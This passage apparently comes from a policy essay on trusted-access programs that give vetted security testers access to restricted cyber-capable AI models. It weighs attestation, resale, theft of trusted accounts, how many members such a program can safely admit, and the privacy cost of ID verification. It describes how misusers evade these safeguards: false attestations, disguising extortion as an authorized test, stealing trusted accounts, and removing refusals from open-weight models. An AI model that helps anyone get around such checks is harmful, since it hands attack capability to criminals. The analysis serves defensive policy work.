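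Some of these rules are much easier to enforce than others. Anthropic's console keeps a workspace inactive until its key settings meet the rules, but applicants only have to attest that they have background checks and organization-controlled devices in place. OpenAI likewise announced in April that organizations could attest to secure logins instead of using its own setting. A dishonest or careless firm can make a false statement, much as the truck driver did. Random audits would make such statements more reliable, and a company could start by auditing the members with access to its most permissive models.

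Resale is a risk because a market for cheap or restricted AI access already exists. One account in Anthropic's biology cases resold access, and another group advertised cheap Claude access but secretly used a different model and stole its customers' logins. Anthropic's separate approval for client work and OpenAI's partner program are meant to prevent resale. OpenAI says its partners' safeguards can include defined testing scopes, logging and human oversight.

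These rules stop customers from using the model directly, but customers still receive its results. If a customer lies about owning a server, the partner's staff may find a way into it and give the customer the details in a report. The partner therefore has to check the customer's permission as carefully as the AI company checked the partner.

Permanent prohibitions mostly stop people who reveal what they are doing. Criminals like the BlackCat attackers could ask the model for help with what looks like an authorized test, then carry out the extortion without mentioning it. Withdrawing someone's access also cannot recover an exploit they have already saved, although it does stop them from using the model to make another.

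### Whether exemptions concentrate the risk

One objection to trusted access is that each approval creates another account worth stealing. A thief who takes a verified tester's account can use the model to write many exploits that it refuses to write for ordinary accounts.

There is good evidence that criminals seek trusted status. Anthropic reports that some groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programs. One group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Government email accounts are also valuable to criminals because people trust the addresses. TechRadar reports a claim by the security firm Abnormal AI that criminals sell stolen US government accounts, including some from the FBI, for as little as $40.

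Supporters of the programs reply that attackers don't need them, because attackers can use ordinary commercial accounts or run an open-weight model on their own computers with no monitoring. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, before it launched its verification program. Closing the programs would also push cyber defenders toward unmonitored models, as Hugging Face found when commercial safeguards blocked its investigation of a live attack.

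This reply is convincing only when the restricted model isn't much better than the freely available ones. Suppose a criminal could carry out 80 of 100 planned attacks with an open-weight model and 85 with the restricted model. Stealing a trusted account then makes five more attacks possible, but with a much higher risk of being identified. If the open-weight model is good enough for only 20 of the attacks, a stolen account adds 65, and the criminal has a strong reason to steal one.

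The number of people in a trusted-access program should depend on how much more capable the model is than those anyone can download. A company can admit thousands of people to a model with a small lead, because abuse would add little to what attackers can already do. For a model with a large lead, it makes sense to start with a few dozen users on controlled machines and admit more as downloadable models catch up. The company should measure the lead with safeguards switched off, since attackers can remove an open-weight model's refusals.

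A scanning service like the one Anthropic runs with Mythos 5 helps some defenders without giving them accounts that attackers would want to steal. It can't replace trusted access for penetration testers and malware analysts, who need to work with the model directly.

### What members give up in privacy

Nearly everyone who goes through verification is honest, so honest people bear nearly all of the loss of privacy. In the hypothetical program, 9,995 honest members hand over their documents so that the company can keep out or trace a handful of dishonest people.

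OpenAI's process includes a government ID, further identity checks and signals such as the condition of the user's device, according to Biometric Update. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* notes that Persona runs the check for Claude, but Anthropic is the data controller and so remains responsible for how the data is used.

In February 2026 researchers found nearly 2,500 files of Persona's website code publicly accessible on a server authorized for US government use. Fortune (2026) reported that the files described 269 checks, including facial recognition against watchlists and searches for negative news coverage. Persona replied that the exposed domain held "zero customer data", according to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*.

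If that is right, nobody's passport leaked. The files are still evidence of how much such a company can look up about a person who thinks they are only proving their name. They don't show which of the 269 checks OpenAI or Anthropic uses, but OpenAI and Anthropic could easily tell applicants.

Identity data becomes more sensitive when someone can link it to testers' conversations. A thief who had both would learn which people hold powerful access and which organizations are easiest to break into.

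Members also can't be sure the terms they accept will last. In April, OpenAI promised not to train on conversations from accounts that use its advanced security setting. Its November plan to train on Blue sessions included individual members, even though they had to use that setting by then.

Companies could verify identities with less risk to users' privacy. After checking an ID, they could delete the image and keep only a scrambled code derived from the document number, which would still let them recognize a banned person who tried to return with the same document. They could also store identities separately from conversations and require two employees to approve any request to link them.

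Testers can protect their clients by replacing names and addresses with placeholders before pasting anything into a prompt. But a reviewer would then find it harder to check whether the tester had permission to attack the client's system, and an honest tester who was wrongly flagged might need those details to get the exemption back.
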